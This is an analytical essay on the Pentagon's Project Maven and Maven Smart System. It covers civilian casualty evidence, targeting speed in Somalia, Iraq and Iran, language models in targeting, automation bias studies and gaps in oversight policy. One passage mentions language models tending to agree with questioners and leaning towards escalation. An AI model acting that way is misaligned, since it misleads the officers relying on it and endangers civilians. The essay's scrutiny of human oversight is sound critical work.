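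The official count is far lower. In early 2020 US Africa Command acknowledged only two civilian casualties from more than a decade of operations in Somalia, a woman and a child killed near the town of El Buur in April 2018, according to The Intercept (2020). The command's files listed seven reports of attacks by American and allied forces in the first half of 2019 that had allegedly killed or wounded at least 18 civilians, but it accepted none of these casualties. According to The Intercept (2023), a Pentagon investigation found that the people involved in the El Buur strike had followed standard procedures. Because the command recognises so few civilian deaths, it can't use its own figures to show that software reduced them.

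The rules for strikes changed around the time the software arrived. In March 2017 President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Commanders there had previously needed near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The administration loosened those rules and let officers further down the chain of command approve strikes, and the military made more use of private contractors. An analyst who had watched drone video for strikes in Afghanistan and Somalia told The Intercept that a strike in Afghanistan normally had to meet five conditions, while in Africa the conditions "were lessened". He said he "never really figured out what was a go or no-go in Somalia".

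These changes could account for the whole increase. Common Dreams quotes a count of 63 American strikes in Somalia in 2019, more than the 48 that President Obama ordered there in eight years. Shabibi points out that a project meant to find targets faster would also be expected to increase strikes. But the operators in Somalia disconnected the early software, so it can't have been finding many targets for them during at least part of the second period. Maven arrived in December 2017, but nobody has published when it began to influence strikes.

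The same weaknesses limit what the study can prove about benefits. If Maven had saved ten civilians in those two years, Airwars would still have recorded a rise from 25 deaths to 79, with no sign that the number could have been 89. Shabibi's conclusion is correct as he worded it, but it doesn't show that Maven made no difference. It is still a serious problem for anyone who claims that the software protected civilians, because they have no better data.

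The article contains no response from the Pentagon. Palantir, which became central to the project after Google left, told Shabibi that Maven's technology was critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war", but its quoted reply includes no figures.

To settle the question, researchers would need to know which strikes followed a detection by the software, so they could compare them with other strikes in the same place under the same rules. Shabibi writes that the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes those were. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) reports that in March 2026 a military spokesperson said the military had "no way of knowing" whether it had used AI in specific strikes. If that is true, the Pentagon can't make the comparison either.

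## From sorting video to choosing targets

Maven's first detectors drew boxes on drone video, and an analyst decided which boxes to examine more closely. By 2026 an officer could click on a box, choose an aircraft to attack whatever was in it, and order the strike, all on the same screen. This change came partly from better detectors and partly from connecting the boxes to a map, to other kinds of intelligence and finally to weapons.

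### A dot with coordinates

The battlefield map that Cukor had wanted from Google would show each detected object as a white dot. An officer could click on a dot to get its coordinates and aim at them. The military already had several digital maps, but Cukor wanted one that included AI. Bateman and Manson recount that his plan was controversial within the Maven team. After Google left, he called Palantir, whose data software he already believed in, and pitched the idea, which became the Maven Smart System.

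Coordinates make a detection useful to more people. A box around a truck helps an analyst who is watching the video, but once the software has worked out the truck's coordinates, an artillery crew can hit it without seeing the video.

The think tank CSIS gives a detailed public account of the system in *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* In the Pentagon's demonstrations, a strike goes roughly like this:

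1. A detector puts a yellow box around a possible target in live drone or satellite video.
2. The user selects the target.
3. The software proposes aircraft or other weapons that could reach it, and compares them by time to strike, distance and fuel.
4. The user picks one and orders the strike.
5. The user watches the result on a video feed.

CSIS also writes that the system can speed up decisions without loss of rigour, but it reports no test of that claim and relies partly on unpublished Palantir documents. Its account is therefore more reliable on the system's features than on the quality of the decisions.

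Maven can now combine drone video with radar, intercepted signals and documents, and by 2024 Central Command's version drew on 179 sources. Analysts used to consult separate systems, and sometimes printouts from terminals in different places. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in March 2026 that the work used to take "eight or nine systems", with people moving detections between them by hand. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) quotes a less exact count of "six, eight, ten".

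Cukor said that same month that people used to spend 97 percent of their time getting the data together and 3 percent analysing it. He was complaining rather than reporting a measurement, and Shanahan had put the share of mundane work at 80 percent in 2017. But if Cukor was roughly right, an analyst on a 12-hour shift had about 22 minutes for analysis, and combining the sources would save far more time than a better detector would.

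### From twelve hours to one minute

The Army's XVIII Airborne Corps became Maven's main tester. In 2020 it began a series of live-fire exercises called Scarlet Dragon, the first of them at Fort Bragg in North Carolina. Software found a tank in satellite images, a person approved it as a target, and the system signalled a rocket launcher to fire. Accounts differ on whether the tank was inflatable or decommissioned. The process took 743 minutes, or more than 12 hours.

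By 2024 the corps had reportedly cut the 12 hours to less than a minute. The two times may not cover the same steps, and a tank on a training range is an easier target than a pickup in a town. Still, passing information between people and machines presumably took up much of the 12 hours, and software can remove most of that delay.

The corps began using the system in a real war in February 2022, when Russia invaded Ukraine and the corps sent people to help US European Command set up a targeting cell. The detectors could not yet cope with snow or tanks. Staff gathered more satellite images, asked Microsoft and Amazon for better algorithms, and retrained the software overnight on the column of Russian tanks heading for Kyiv. They then shared locations with the Ukrainians, who sometimes acted within seconds.

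In Ukraine, the Americans did not call these locations targets, even though somebody else was about to shell them. According to Bateman and Manson, the Americans chose a term that fell just short of the legal definition of a target to stay out of trouble, but they got into trouble anyway. Central Command has since used similar language about Iran, telling Manson that AI tools help generate "points of interest", a phrase that might once have meant video clips an analyst should watch.

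Also in 2022, the Biden administration split the programme between two organisations. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) took over the detectors and other work on imagery, while the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office paid for the Smart System's licences and managed its text functions. Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, who took charge of NGA that June, at first suspected Maven was careless about the principles of targeting, but later called it "important work".

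### Eighty targets an hour

The best-known estimate of the system's speed comes from one senior targeting officer, whom Manson quoted in 2024. He thought he could decide on 80 targets an hour with Maven and 30 without it, or one every 45 seconds instead of every two minutes. His estimate covers only his own pace and not the accuracy of his decisions.

According to an assessment of the 2023 and 2024 Scarlet Dragon exercises, quoted by CSIS, the corps matched the targeting cell of the 2003 invasion of Iraq with about 20 people. The 2003 cell, widely considered the most efficient in American history, "benefitted from more than two thousand staff members".

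Twenty people sat in the corps's cell, but the wording suggests that the 2,000 may include staff who supported the earlier cell from elsewhere. If so, a fair count for the corps might also include the people who label images for NGA and the engineers who maintain Palantir's software. The comparison is also between an exercise and a war. The saving in staff is probably still large, because the 2003 staff had to move much of the information by hand. If both cells handled the same number of targets, each person in the newer one was responsible for 100 times as many.

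### The strikes of February 2024

On the night of 2 February 2024 the United States carried out about 85 attacks in Iraq and Syria on Iranian-backed militias and forces aligned with the Iraqi government. Schuyler Moore, Central Command's chief technology officer, told Bloomberg that month that Maven's algorithms had helped to identify the targets. "We've been using computer vision to identify where there might be threats," she said. According to Airwars, this was the first time the military had publicly said so about individual strikes. Central Command also said Maven had located rocket launchers in Yemen and vessels in the Red Sea.

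One of the attacks hit al-Qaim, an Iraqi town on the Syrian border, and killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old construction student. In a review released in summer 2025, the Pentagon acknowledged one civilian casualty from the strikes, whom Airwars identified as al-Rawi. In an earlier report, the military had admitted two civilian deaths that day without saying whether they occurred in Iraq or Syria.

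Airwars estimated that the al-Qaim strike killed up to three civilians. Most sources described al-Rawi and another man, Sattar al-Jughaifi, as civilians, but one listed them among a militia brigade's "martyrs", so Airwars counted the two only in its maximum estimate. The Pentagon's later admission makes al-Rawi's civilian status much more certain.

How he died is still in dispute. In 2024 his family believed that American strikes had hit three houses where a militia stored weapons, and that a secondary explosion had killed him. His brother Anmar described the stored rockets firing off for hours (Tawfeeq, *'We hold the US responsible,' says brother of Iraqi student killed*). The Independent's *AI, a dead student, and US airstrikes* (2026), a joint investigation with Airwars, reported that a US missile had destroyed a car he was standing next to.

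Moore's statement links Maven to that night's targets, but not specifically to the house or car hit when al-Rawi was killed, and the military says it can't tell which strikes used AI. If a detector picked out the site, it may have correctly identified what was there. A weapons store is a legitimate military target, and al-Rawi could have died because he lived nearby and had stepped outside when he heard the noise.

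### Language models

In November 2024 Palantir announced that its software on classified networks would run Claude, a large language model made by Anthropic. Such models learn from vast amounts of text and can answer questions or summarise documents. According to Manson, Claude speeds up the steps that come after trucks are found in video. It doesn't find the trucks itself.

Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at NGA, told her that language models can find patterns over time in thousands of detections. They also help analysts interpret what an enemy intends and suggest how to respond. For example, where an analyst might once have counted trucks at a depot each morning for a month, a model can now report that the number is rising and propose a reason. To check that reason, the analyst would have to go back to the detections, and perhaps to the video.

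Language models have their own weaknesses. Bateman and Manson discuss the models' tendency to agree with the questioner, and research in which models leaned towards escalation. Operators can have a model check its own answer first, but it's unclear how much the military relies on such safeguards.

An anonymous NGA official told Manson that computer vision had made targeting ten times faster and that language models made it another five times faster. GZERO Media (2026) describes the fivefold gain as a rise from about 1,000 targets a day to 5,000. Both accounts come from Manson's reporting, so they don't confirm each other. They describe how many targets the system could process, which is far more than the military has ever reported striking in a day.

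The supplier has since changed, at least in part. In 2026 Anthropic refused to drop contract terms that barred the Pentagon from using Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon labelled the company a "supply chain risk", President Trump ordered agencies to stop using Claude within six months, and Anthropic went to court. Cumhuriyet's *ABD ordusunun İran saldırılarında Grok kullandığı iddia edildi* (2026) reports that a senior Pentagon official said in June that the military had used Grok, a model from Elon Musk's xAI, in its attacks on Iran. Manson had reported that the military was using Claude in the same war, and both reports can be true because the system can run more than one model.

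### A thousand targets in a day

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. US Central Command said its forces hit 1,000 targets on the first day and more than 13,000 by 9 April, according to Vision of Humanity's *How AI is rewriting the rules of modern warfare*. The Washington Post, as quoted in Georgia Tech's *US Military Leans Into AI for Attack on Iran* (2026), attributed the first day's pace partly to AI. CSIS says that pace was ten times what was possible before the Maven Smart System, but doesn't say which earlier campaign it used for comparison.

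Officers would have averaged 86 seconds per target only if a single team had made every decision, one after another, within the day's 86,400 seconds. If 50 teams had shared the work, each would have had 72 minutes per target. Planners may also have approved many of the fixed sites, such as air bases, weeks or months earlier. Manson distinguishes these from "dynamic" targets, such as mobile launchers, which forces find and attack during the fighting. The published totals don't separate the two, though an officer may have spent days on an air base and less than a minute on a launcher.

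The pace also fell. Forces struck about 6,000 targets in the first ten days, or 600 a day, and the remaining 7,000 or so over the next four weeks, or about 250 a day. By July Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command, was reportedly telling Washington that the list of targets had been "mostly exhausted", a remark Axios attributed to unnamed sources (O'Connor, 2026, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*). A system that could process 5,000 targets a day would have got through the whole campaign's list in less than three days, so the software probably didn't limit the number of strikes.

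Cooper said publicly that AI had cut some processes from days or hours to seconds, but he didn't specify how long people then took to review the results. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that the time for review was "exceedingly small" and that "mistakes will be made". Feldstein is an informed critic, but his statement isn't a measurement of review time.

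### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, a strike destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh girls' school in Minab, in southern Iran. It killed 156 civilians, including 120 children, according to O'Connor. The military opened an investigation in March. In July, CNN reported that the Pentagon had delayed the related intelligence review (The Jerusalem Post, *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*). Members of Congress demanded the investigation's findings that month (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*), but the Pentagon still had not released them in late November.

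In September, a UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had struck the school and a sports facility, and that both attacks were war crimes, according to AsiaOne's *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026). Rona (2026) writes in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission's Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran* that the mission blamed the school strike on a reckless failure to verify the target, but thinks the mission could have made a more convincing case. Such a failure can happen whether a person or a program proposed the target.

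The evidence about AI is much weaker. A preliminary military inquiry found that outdated intelligence was the likely cause of the strike, according to an NPR interview with Manson that Stealth Edit Watch reproduces. NPR added that nobody had confirmed a role for AI and that the Pentagon was still investigating whether Maven had played any part. Since then, news reports citing US officials have also blamed ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. O'Connor calls the strike an "AI-linked miscalculation", which goes further than any official finding released by late November.

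If the intelligence was out of date, planners could have made the same mistake with paper files. A detector can mark a building correctly without anyone noticing that the description attached to it is years old. Larry Lewis, who advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian casualties often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and that AI that copies existing tasks "can speed up that type of error". Recent images might have shown a playground or children arriving in the morning. Maven was supposed to give analysts more time to look for details like these.

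### A permanent programme

The Pentagon was expanding the system well before the war. In May 2024 it gave Palantir a five-year, $480 million contract to turn a prototype with a limited number of operators into a product for thousands of users at five commands (Albon, 2024, *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools*). A year later it raised the contract's ceiling above $1 billion.

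On 9 March 2026, nine days into the war, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered that the Smart System, Maven's main product, become a programme of record by the end of September. Shanahan had avoided such programmes in 2017. Feinberg also moved the system's oversight entirely to the Chief Digital and AI Office. Eight days before the deadline, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reported that Feinberg had ordered the switch to a programme of record but did not confirm that it had happened.

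For fiscal 2027 the Pentagon requested $2.3 billion for the Smart System and a related programme, the Joint Fires Network. Both belong to a wider effort to connect sensors with commanders. GAO found in April 2025 that the Pentagon had neither set concrete goals for that effort nor tracked its progress. Work's founding memo also lacked measurements.

James Mazol, a senior Pentagon official, told a conference in September that the system had grown from about 50,000 users in January to more than 100,000. Many of them are not involved in strikes. The Alaska State Defense Force used it to track supplies after a typhoon, and the National Guard Bureau also has it. The total may also include people who seldom log in. In 2024, Central Command had about 13,000 accounts, but only about 2,500 people used the system several times a week.

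### What people still approve

The US military says that commanders always make the final decision to strike. In the demonstrations, a person selects the target, chooses the weapon and gives the order. Stanley described selecting a target as "Left click, right click, left click." Users can also reject targets and rank them by priority, and analysts remain responsible for checking the detectors' labels.

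Pentagon policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Manson considers this vague and thinks it implies supervising the system more than making each decision. None of the official statements about Iran includes a minimum review time or the number of proposed targets that people rejected. The number rejected would be especially informative. If officers turned down one target in five, they were probably examining them, while a rejection rate near zero could mean either excellent software or very little checking.

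### Why there are more decisions to make

Detection software eases the shortage of people to watch video, but somebody has to decide what to do about each object it finds. When the software only drew a box on a screen, the analyst could often ignore it. Once it also attached coordinates and a list of available weapons, each box became a possible strike that an officer had to accept or refuse.

Manson reported that before computer vision, the military could handle fewer than 100 targets a day. The table combines her figures with the targeting officer's two minutes and 45 seconds, which come from a different setting, so it gives only a rough idea of the workload.

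| | Targets a day | Time per decision | Total decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before computer vision | 100 | 2 minutes | 3.3 hours |
| With computer vision | 1,000 | 45 seconds | 12.5 hours |
| With language models | 5,000 | 45 seconds | 62.5 hours |

Each decision takes less than half as long, but the total time rises almost nineteenfold. To get through 5,000 targets in the original 3.3 hours, officers would have to decide on each in 2.4 seconds. More officers could share the work, but needing few staff is one of the system's main selling points.

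Cukor had hoped that one analyst would eventually do two or three times as much work, and the targeting officer's estimate comes to 2.7 times. Commanders didn't have to use the time saved to process more targets. With the same 62.5 hours of work and only 100 targets a day, officers could have spent more than 37 minutes on each. But Feldstein told O'Connor that the military uses these systems mainly to generate as many potential high-value targets as possible, and that leaders have confused the pace of strikes with success in war.

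## Whether machine sorting restored human oversight

The pace of the Iran campaign doesn't show whether machine sorting helped or harmed oversight, because commanders could have used the time Maven saved to examine each target more carefully. People oversee a decision when they can see the relevant evidence, judge it in the time available, and change or stop what follows.

Those who think the software restored oversight argue that footage nobody studied had no human oversight, and that the software flags the important moments in it for people, who still decide what to do about them. Shanahan argued much of this when he ran the project, and hoped analysts would finally have time to think.

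Those who think the software displaced oversight reply that people don't see what it fails to flag. They add that whoever chose the object classes and the threshold has already decided much of what counts as important, and that a flag is a suggestion, which is easier to accept than to question. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist at Lancaster University, argues in *Algorithmic Warfare and the Reinvention of Accuracy* that promoting automated analysis as AI "can only serve to exacerbate" targeting that is already indiscriminate and for which nobody is politically or legally accountable.

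### Footage that nobody watches

Some footage, such as the tactical drone video Frank Kendall saw in Baghdad, had no oversight before Maven, and even a poor detector improves on that. But crews were already watching the Air Force's live feeds, and people's lives were more likely to depend on those feeds than on anything in the archive.

Reviewing more footage improves human oversight only if what analysts see can change decisions. For example, if software searching last month's video finds children arriving each morning at a building on a target list, the analyst who sees the clip needs to be able to get someone to take the building off the list.

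Maven's early users still watched the whole video, so the critics' point about unflagged footage applies less to them. It applies more to officers who work from the dots on the Maven Smart System's map, because they have little chance of noticing a truck that isn't marked with a dot.

Defenders of machine sorting can reply that people were filtering the footage long before 2017. A ground commander decided where the camera pointed, so it didn't record the next street. Tired analysts overlooked things. Habit also led people to dismiss evidence, as when the drone crew in Uruzgan expected fighters and discounted reports of children. These examples show that analysts never had a complete view of the battlefield, but they don't show that software filters as well as people did, because the two fail in different ways.

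An analyst who loses concentration misses something on one feed, but the analyst on the next feed may be alert. A detector that can't distinguish a grey truck from a grey roof will make the same mistake on every feed until somebody replaces it. Analysts also share blind spots, especially after the same briefing, but any one of them may still notice something odd and mention it.

Engineers can measure what a detector misses by testing it on labelled footage, but nobody can go back and measure what a tired airman overlooked in 2011. The military could therefore know far more about its software's misses than it ever knew about its analysts'. If it doesn't run those tests, the software is probably the more dangerous filter, because a single fault can affect a hundred feeds at once.

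### What counts as important

The argument that machine sorting restored human oversight assumes that the software flags the clips that matter. According to the summary of a talk by Suchman in *Artificial Intelligence & Modern Warfare*, Maven's defenders argued that it would make drone operations more effective, partly by recognising people more accurately. Better recognition helps when everyone agrees on what to look for but it is hard to notice, as with the shepherd who walked into the path of a strike.

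Machine sorting helps less when everyone has noticed the same thing and misunderstood it. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes a firefight in Afghanistan in August 2009, when he led a platoon of Army Rangers. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in. His snipers reported movement through their scopes, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire, and they fired on the wrong location. Two Rangers were wounded.

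Ramos thinks an AI system might have changed the outcome by combining the sensor feeds and flagging contradictions, though he opposes letting a machine make the decision to kill. Such a system might have given him the reason he needed to doubt that these people were the enemy. A detector that put a box labelled "person" on the ridge, by contrast, would have added one more piece of evidence consistent with the rest, and might have made him more confident in the mistake.

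The critics are right that choosing the object classes and the threshold partly decides what matters before an analyst sees anything. But human analysts already worked from instructions, and the list of 38 kinds of object is a narrower version of those. The analysts in the Helmand friendly-fire case, for example, said their training let them interrupt for only a few specific reasons.

Unlike an analyst, a detector can't report something that isn't on the list. A commander could change a live crew's instructions with one message in a chat room, while adding a new class of object to a detector means finding, labelling and training on new pictures. The detector's threshold is a single number, so it is much easier to change. If the people watching a feed can lower it when they expect an ambush, they keep more of the judgment than if an engineer fixed it months earlier.

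Suchman's deeper objection would apply even to a perfect detector. In *Imaginaries of omniscience*, she argues that the military treats the ambiguity of relations between people on the ground as noise from which it can extract a clear signal. Better software can remove some visual noise, such as haze over a road, but image processing can't settle whether a man in a truck is a fighter. The answer may depend partly on who is describing him. At Barisha, finding the van did not establish who was inside.

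In an essay for the Los Angeles Review of Books, Suchman calls the American claim of precision in targeted killings fallacious and says that the growing automation of these operations is a related problem. Her argument is a strong objection to using a detector's accuracy as evidence that strikes are accurate. But her conclusion that automated analysis can only make things worse goes too far. Software that detects a bystander before a missile launch could save that person, provided the crew treats unidentified people as civilians. The figures from Somalia can't settle the matter, since they don't show which strikes involved the software.

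### When the software is wrong

The case that machine sorting restored human oversight depends most on people still making the decisions, which the US military says they do. But a person who approves everything the software proposes adds very little oversight. In September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026).

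An article in War on the Rocks objects to the common phrase "human in the loop" because it suggests continuous oversight, which even conventional weapons don't have. The article refers instead to the human judgment that authorises force before launch. That is a fair description of how weapons work, but it makes the quality of that one judgment even more important.

Automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine more than its reliability justifies, can weaken human oversight. It leads to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person acts on a machine's mistake, such as a box that labels a farmer's pickup as a military truck. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the machine gave no alert.

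*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), published in *International Studies Quarterly* in 2024, describes one of the largest experiments on how people respond to an AI's advice. It tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Each participant had to decide whether an aeroplane belonged to their own country's military or an enemy's.

After five practice rounds with feedback, participants judged ten more planes. They had ten seconds for some and seven for others, and part of each plane was hidden. In most rounds, a supposed teammate then gave them advice. The researchers described this teammate as either an AI program or a human analyst, and as either thoroughly tested and trained or still in testing and training. They chose at random whether the advice was right. Participants could then keep or change their first answer.

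Participants changed their answers in 23 percent of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from AI, the estimated rate was 20 percent for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, peaked at 25 percent for people with a moderate amount, and fell to 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. People who got every practice round right changed their answers after AI advice 18 percent of the time, compared with more than 25 percent for people who got none right.

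Changing an answer was not necessarily a mistake, because the advice was often correct. Participants averaged only 2.65 right answers out of five in practice, barely better than tossing a coin, and someone guessing may be wise to trust a well-tested program. The experiment is therefore better evidence about who takes advice from AI than about how often bad advice misleads a competent person.

The study also suggests that people don't defer only to machines. When told that the adviser was well trained, participants followed a human analyst more often than they followed the AI. Under the old system, drone crews also received suggestions, in the form of an analyst's typed reports.

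### Cadets and experts

Officers may behave differently from the public. For *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) ran the same experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the original study who were also 25 or younger and had attended university.

The cadets were much better at the task, getting 77 percent of their practice answers right, against 52 percent for the comparison group. They were also misled less often. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer for themselves, the researchers estimated that cadets switched to the wrong answer in 8.3 percent of the rounds in which the AI was wrong, and the public in 18.2 percent. The paper's lower figures of 3.9 and 9.0 percent also count rounds in which the AI's advice was correct.

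The estimate accounts for practice scores, so the cadets' greater skill probably doesn't explain the whole gap. The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often for an adviser with extensive testing as for one still in testing, while the public hardly distinguished between the two. Kahn and colleagues think West Point's training may be responsible but say they can't prove it. The cadets had also chosen a military career and won places at a selective academy.

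The paper reports that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44 percent of rounds and the public in 45 percent. These figures are probably misleading because they seem to count a participant as rejecting advice even when the AI agreed with the participant's first answer. Five easy rounds for each of 236 cadets, with AI advice in four rounds out of nine, would give about 524 rounds with advice, close to the paper's total of 516. If that total includes rounds where the AI agreed with the cadet, much of the 44 percent comes from cadets whose first answer was right.

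The 8.3 percent figure may make the cadets look safer than they were, because it counts only people who changed their answer. It leaves out cadets who were already wrong and whom the AI confirmed in their mistake. Ramos made his error on the ridge in much the same way, with every source confirming what he already believed.

Participants in both experiments also gave their own answer before they saw the advice. An analyst using Maven sees the box and the video together, and an officer may see a proposed target before any video. People who have already committed to an answer are probably harder to sway. The military could likewise show reviewers the video before the software's label, but each decision would take longer.

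The cadets' results fit a wider pattern. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. All four without such evidence tested experts on tasks that resembled their own work. Several of the others recruited online workers, who are paid by the task and have little reason to check the AI's answer. Trained analysts may therefore be less prone to automation bias than laboratory studies suggest, though few experiments have tested people doing military work.

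Better software could make reviewers less careful. A 2016 review that Kahn and colleagues cite found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate program than with one whose accuracy varied. In a hypothetical example, a detector gets 20 of 100 flags wrong and reviewers catch 16 of the mistakes, so four get through. A better detector gets only five wrong, but reviewers trust it and catch only two, so three get through. The better detector is safer, but its reviewers prevent fewer mistakes, which weakens the claim that people are in control.

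Ignoring a machine can be as deadly as trusting it. In 2003, failures in the automated systems of Patriot missile batteries contributed to two accidents that killed three people. According to Horowitz and Kahn, operators' practice of leaving the system on its automatic settings made the accidents more likely. In 1988, the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

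### When the software marks nothing

Neither aircraft experiment tested whether people wrongly assume that nothing is there when a machine gives no alert. In the rounds without advice, participants gave one answer and moved on, so they had no alert to wait for. Yet this kind of error, in which an analyst trusts a screen with no boxes on it, matters most for a filter.

Older studies outside the military suggest that the danger is real. In 1999 the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave volunteers a simulated flight task. Some had a computer that monitored the instruments very reliably but not perfectly. When the computer failed to report an event, they were more likely to miss it than volunteers who had no computer and had to watch the instruments themselves.

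Medical images are closer to drone video. In 2013 Andrey Povyakalo and colleagues reanalysed a trial in which specialists read mammograms with and without software that marks suspicious areas. The software helped the weaker specialists detect easy cancers, most of which it had marked, but hindered the best specialists on difficult ones. If drone analysts respond the same way, a filter could improve a unit's average performance while making its most skilled people worse at the hardest cases.

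Training people to question the software's flags won't necessarily help when it fails to flag something. It is also harder for a supervisor to spot an analyst who assumes that unflagged footage is clear. The software can record the click when an officer accepts a false target, but it records nothing when an analyst glances at an unmarked street and looks away.

The military could test for this. Trainers could take recorded video, remove the boxes from some of the vehicles the software had correctly marked, and count how many of those vehicles analysts still report. A second group could watch the same video with no boxes. If the first group finds fewer of the vehicles whose boxes were removed, the software is making analysts watch less carefully.

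### What Pentagon policy covers

The main American policy on human control of weapons is the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09. The department first issued it in 2012 and last updated it in January 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). It requires that commanders and operators be able to apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force with the weapons it covers.

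Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, points out that this phrase lacks a clear definition. American allies use similar language. The Cove, an Australian Army website, quotes Britain's standard of "appropriate human oversight" and NATO's "appropriate levels of judgment and care". A vague standard can fit many kinds of weapon, from a ship's missile defences to a drone over a town, but an officer can't use it to tell whether 45 seconds per target is appropriate.

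The directive defines types of weapon more exactly. Once activated, an autonomous weapon can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* explains that the second type roughly matches what academics call "human in the loop". Senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before development and again before use, but semi-autonomous weapons don't need this review.

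Software that only sorts video for analysts almost certainly falls outside the directive, which excludes unarmed platforms and any system that isn't a weapon system. Maven's first detectors, for example, ran on video from the ScanEagle, an unarmed drone.

The Maven Smart System is harder to classify. The directive's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes weapon systems that alert operators to potential targets or rank selected targets, which seems to describe Maven. But the definition applies only if the Pentagon treats the software as part of a weapon system, a term the directive leaves another document to define. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that people still read the directive as a rule about drones and munitions, and that the directive should also cover the software that selects targets and directs the weapons.

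Even CSIS's proposed definition wouldn't cover a video filter. It applies to software that can select and attack targets without further human action, and a program that chooses which clips an analyst sees does neither. The directive is also meant mainly to prevent unintended attacks, rather than failures such as a bomber whom the software overlooks.

Some of its other rules would still be useful for filters. Military services must train operators in a system's limitations and watch for changes in the environment that call for new tests. If these rules applied to detectors, moving one from Afghanistan's dusty plains to Philippine jungles would presumably trigger a new test before analysts relied on it.

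The Pentagon's 2020 ethical principles for AI cover sorting software because they apply to all of the department's AI. They call for well-defined uses, testing throughout a system's life, and methods that people can audit. These aims are general, and officials acknowledged in an October 2026 report by the GAO, Congress's watchdog, that projects don't always follow them closely, according to Eisner (2026), in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*.

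Outsiders can't easily check which weapons have gone through the review under Directive 3000.09. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reported that Pentagon officials repeatedly declined to say.

### A policy under revision

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum that ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reported that the memorandum also told the military to adopt AI faster and reversed several of the previous administration's oversight requirements. The deadline passed in early September, but it isn't clear whether the Pentagon has issued a new version.

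Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary a week after the memorandum, worried that a rapid update might shorten testing or reduce commanders' ability to exercise judgment. Shanahan had a similar concern. "Speed without proper test and evaluation is a catastrophe waiting to happen," he said, according to Puresource News. The remark carries some weight because he had founded Maven on the idea of fielding software quickly and improving it in use. He and the project's critics seem to agree on more than their positions imply, since both want evidence that the software works.

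Congress may set firmer rules. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would require human supervision of autonomous weapons and military AI, and a way for people to intervene. It would also require records of the data and logic behind each choice of target, and make the Pentagon keep a register of failures and near misses. Liang wrote that summer that the provisions faced an uncertain path through Congress, and that the House version left more to the Pentagon. The Senate draft gives much of the testing to an office whose budget the Pentagon wanted to cut by two-thirds.

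### Five tests of oversight

The Pentagon could settle much of the argument by publishing a few facts about how it uses the software. The table lists five conditions that would make human oversight of a filter real, along with what the public record shows about each.

| Condition | What the Pentagon could publish | What the public record shows |
|---|---|---|
| People check a random sample of unflagged footage | Hours checked and misses found | It isn't publicly established whether anyone does this |
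| Commanders know the miss rate where they operate | Recall by region, weather and type of object | Scattered accuracy figures that nobody explains; the 2019 evaluation is classified |
| A named person is responsible for the threshold | The post, and a log of changes | The offices in charge of the software, but no such person |
| Reviewers have enough time for each decision | Error rates at different speeds | Estimates of speed, but no minimum review time for Iran |
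| Records allow others to review a decision later | What the software flagged and what the reviewer saw | A spokesperson said the military can't tell which strikes used AI |

Public evidence doesn't show that the Pentagon meets any of the five. It may meet some of them in secret, since much about Maven is classified. There is a fairly direct sign of failure only for the last, and even there the military may keep records that nobody has connected to particular strikes.

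Sampling works best if reviewers don't know which clips the software has flagged. A reviewer who knows that the software didn't flag a clip will expect to find nothing in it. Supervisors could avoid this by mixing in flagged clips, which would also make important clips less rare and so easier to spot.

A miss rate is harder to estimate for a single region than for a whole country. If analysts watched all the footage from one valley and found 20 important clips, 18 of which the software had flagged, its measured recall would be 90 percent, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 70 to 97 percent. With 100 important clips and 90 flags, the range narrows to between 83 and 94 percent. A quiet region might take months to produce 100 important clips, and until then commanders there would have to rely on the software with only a rough idea of how much it misses.

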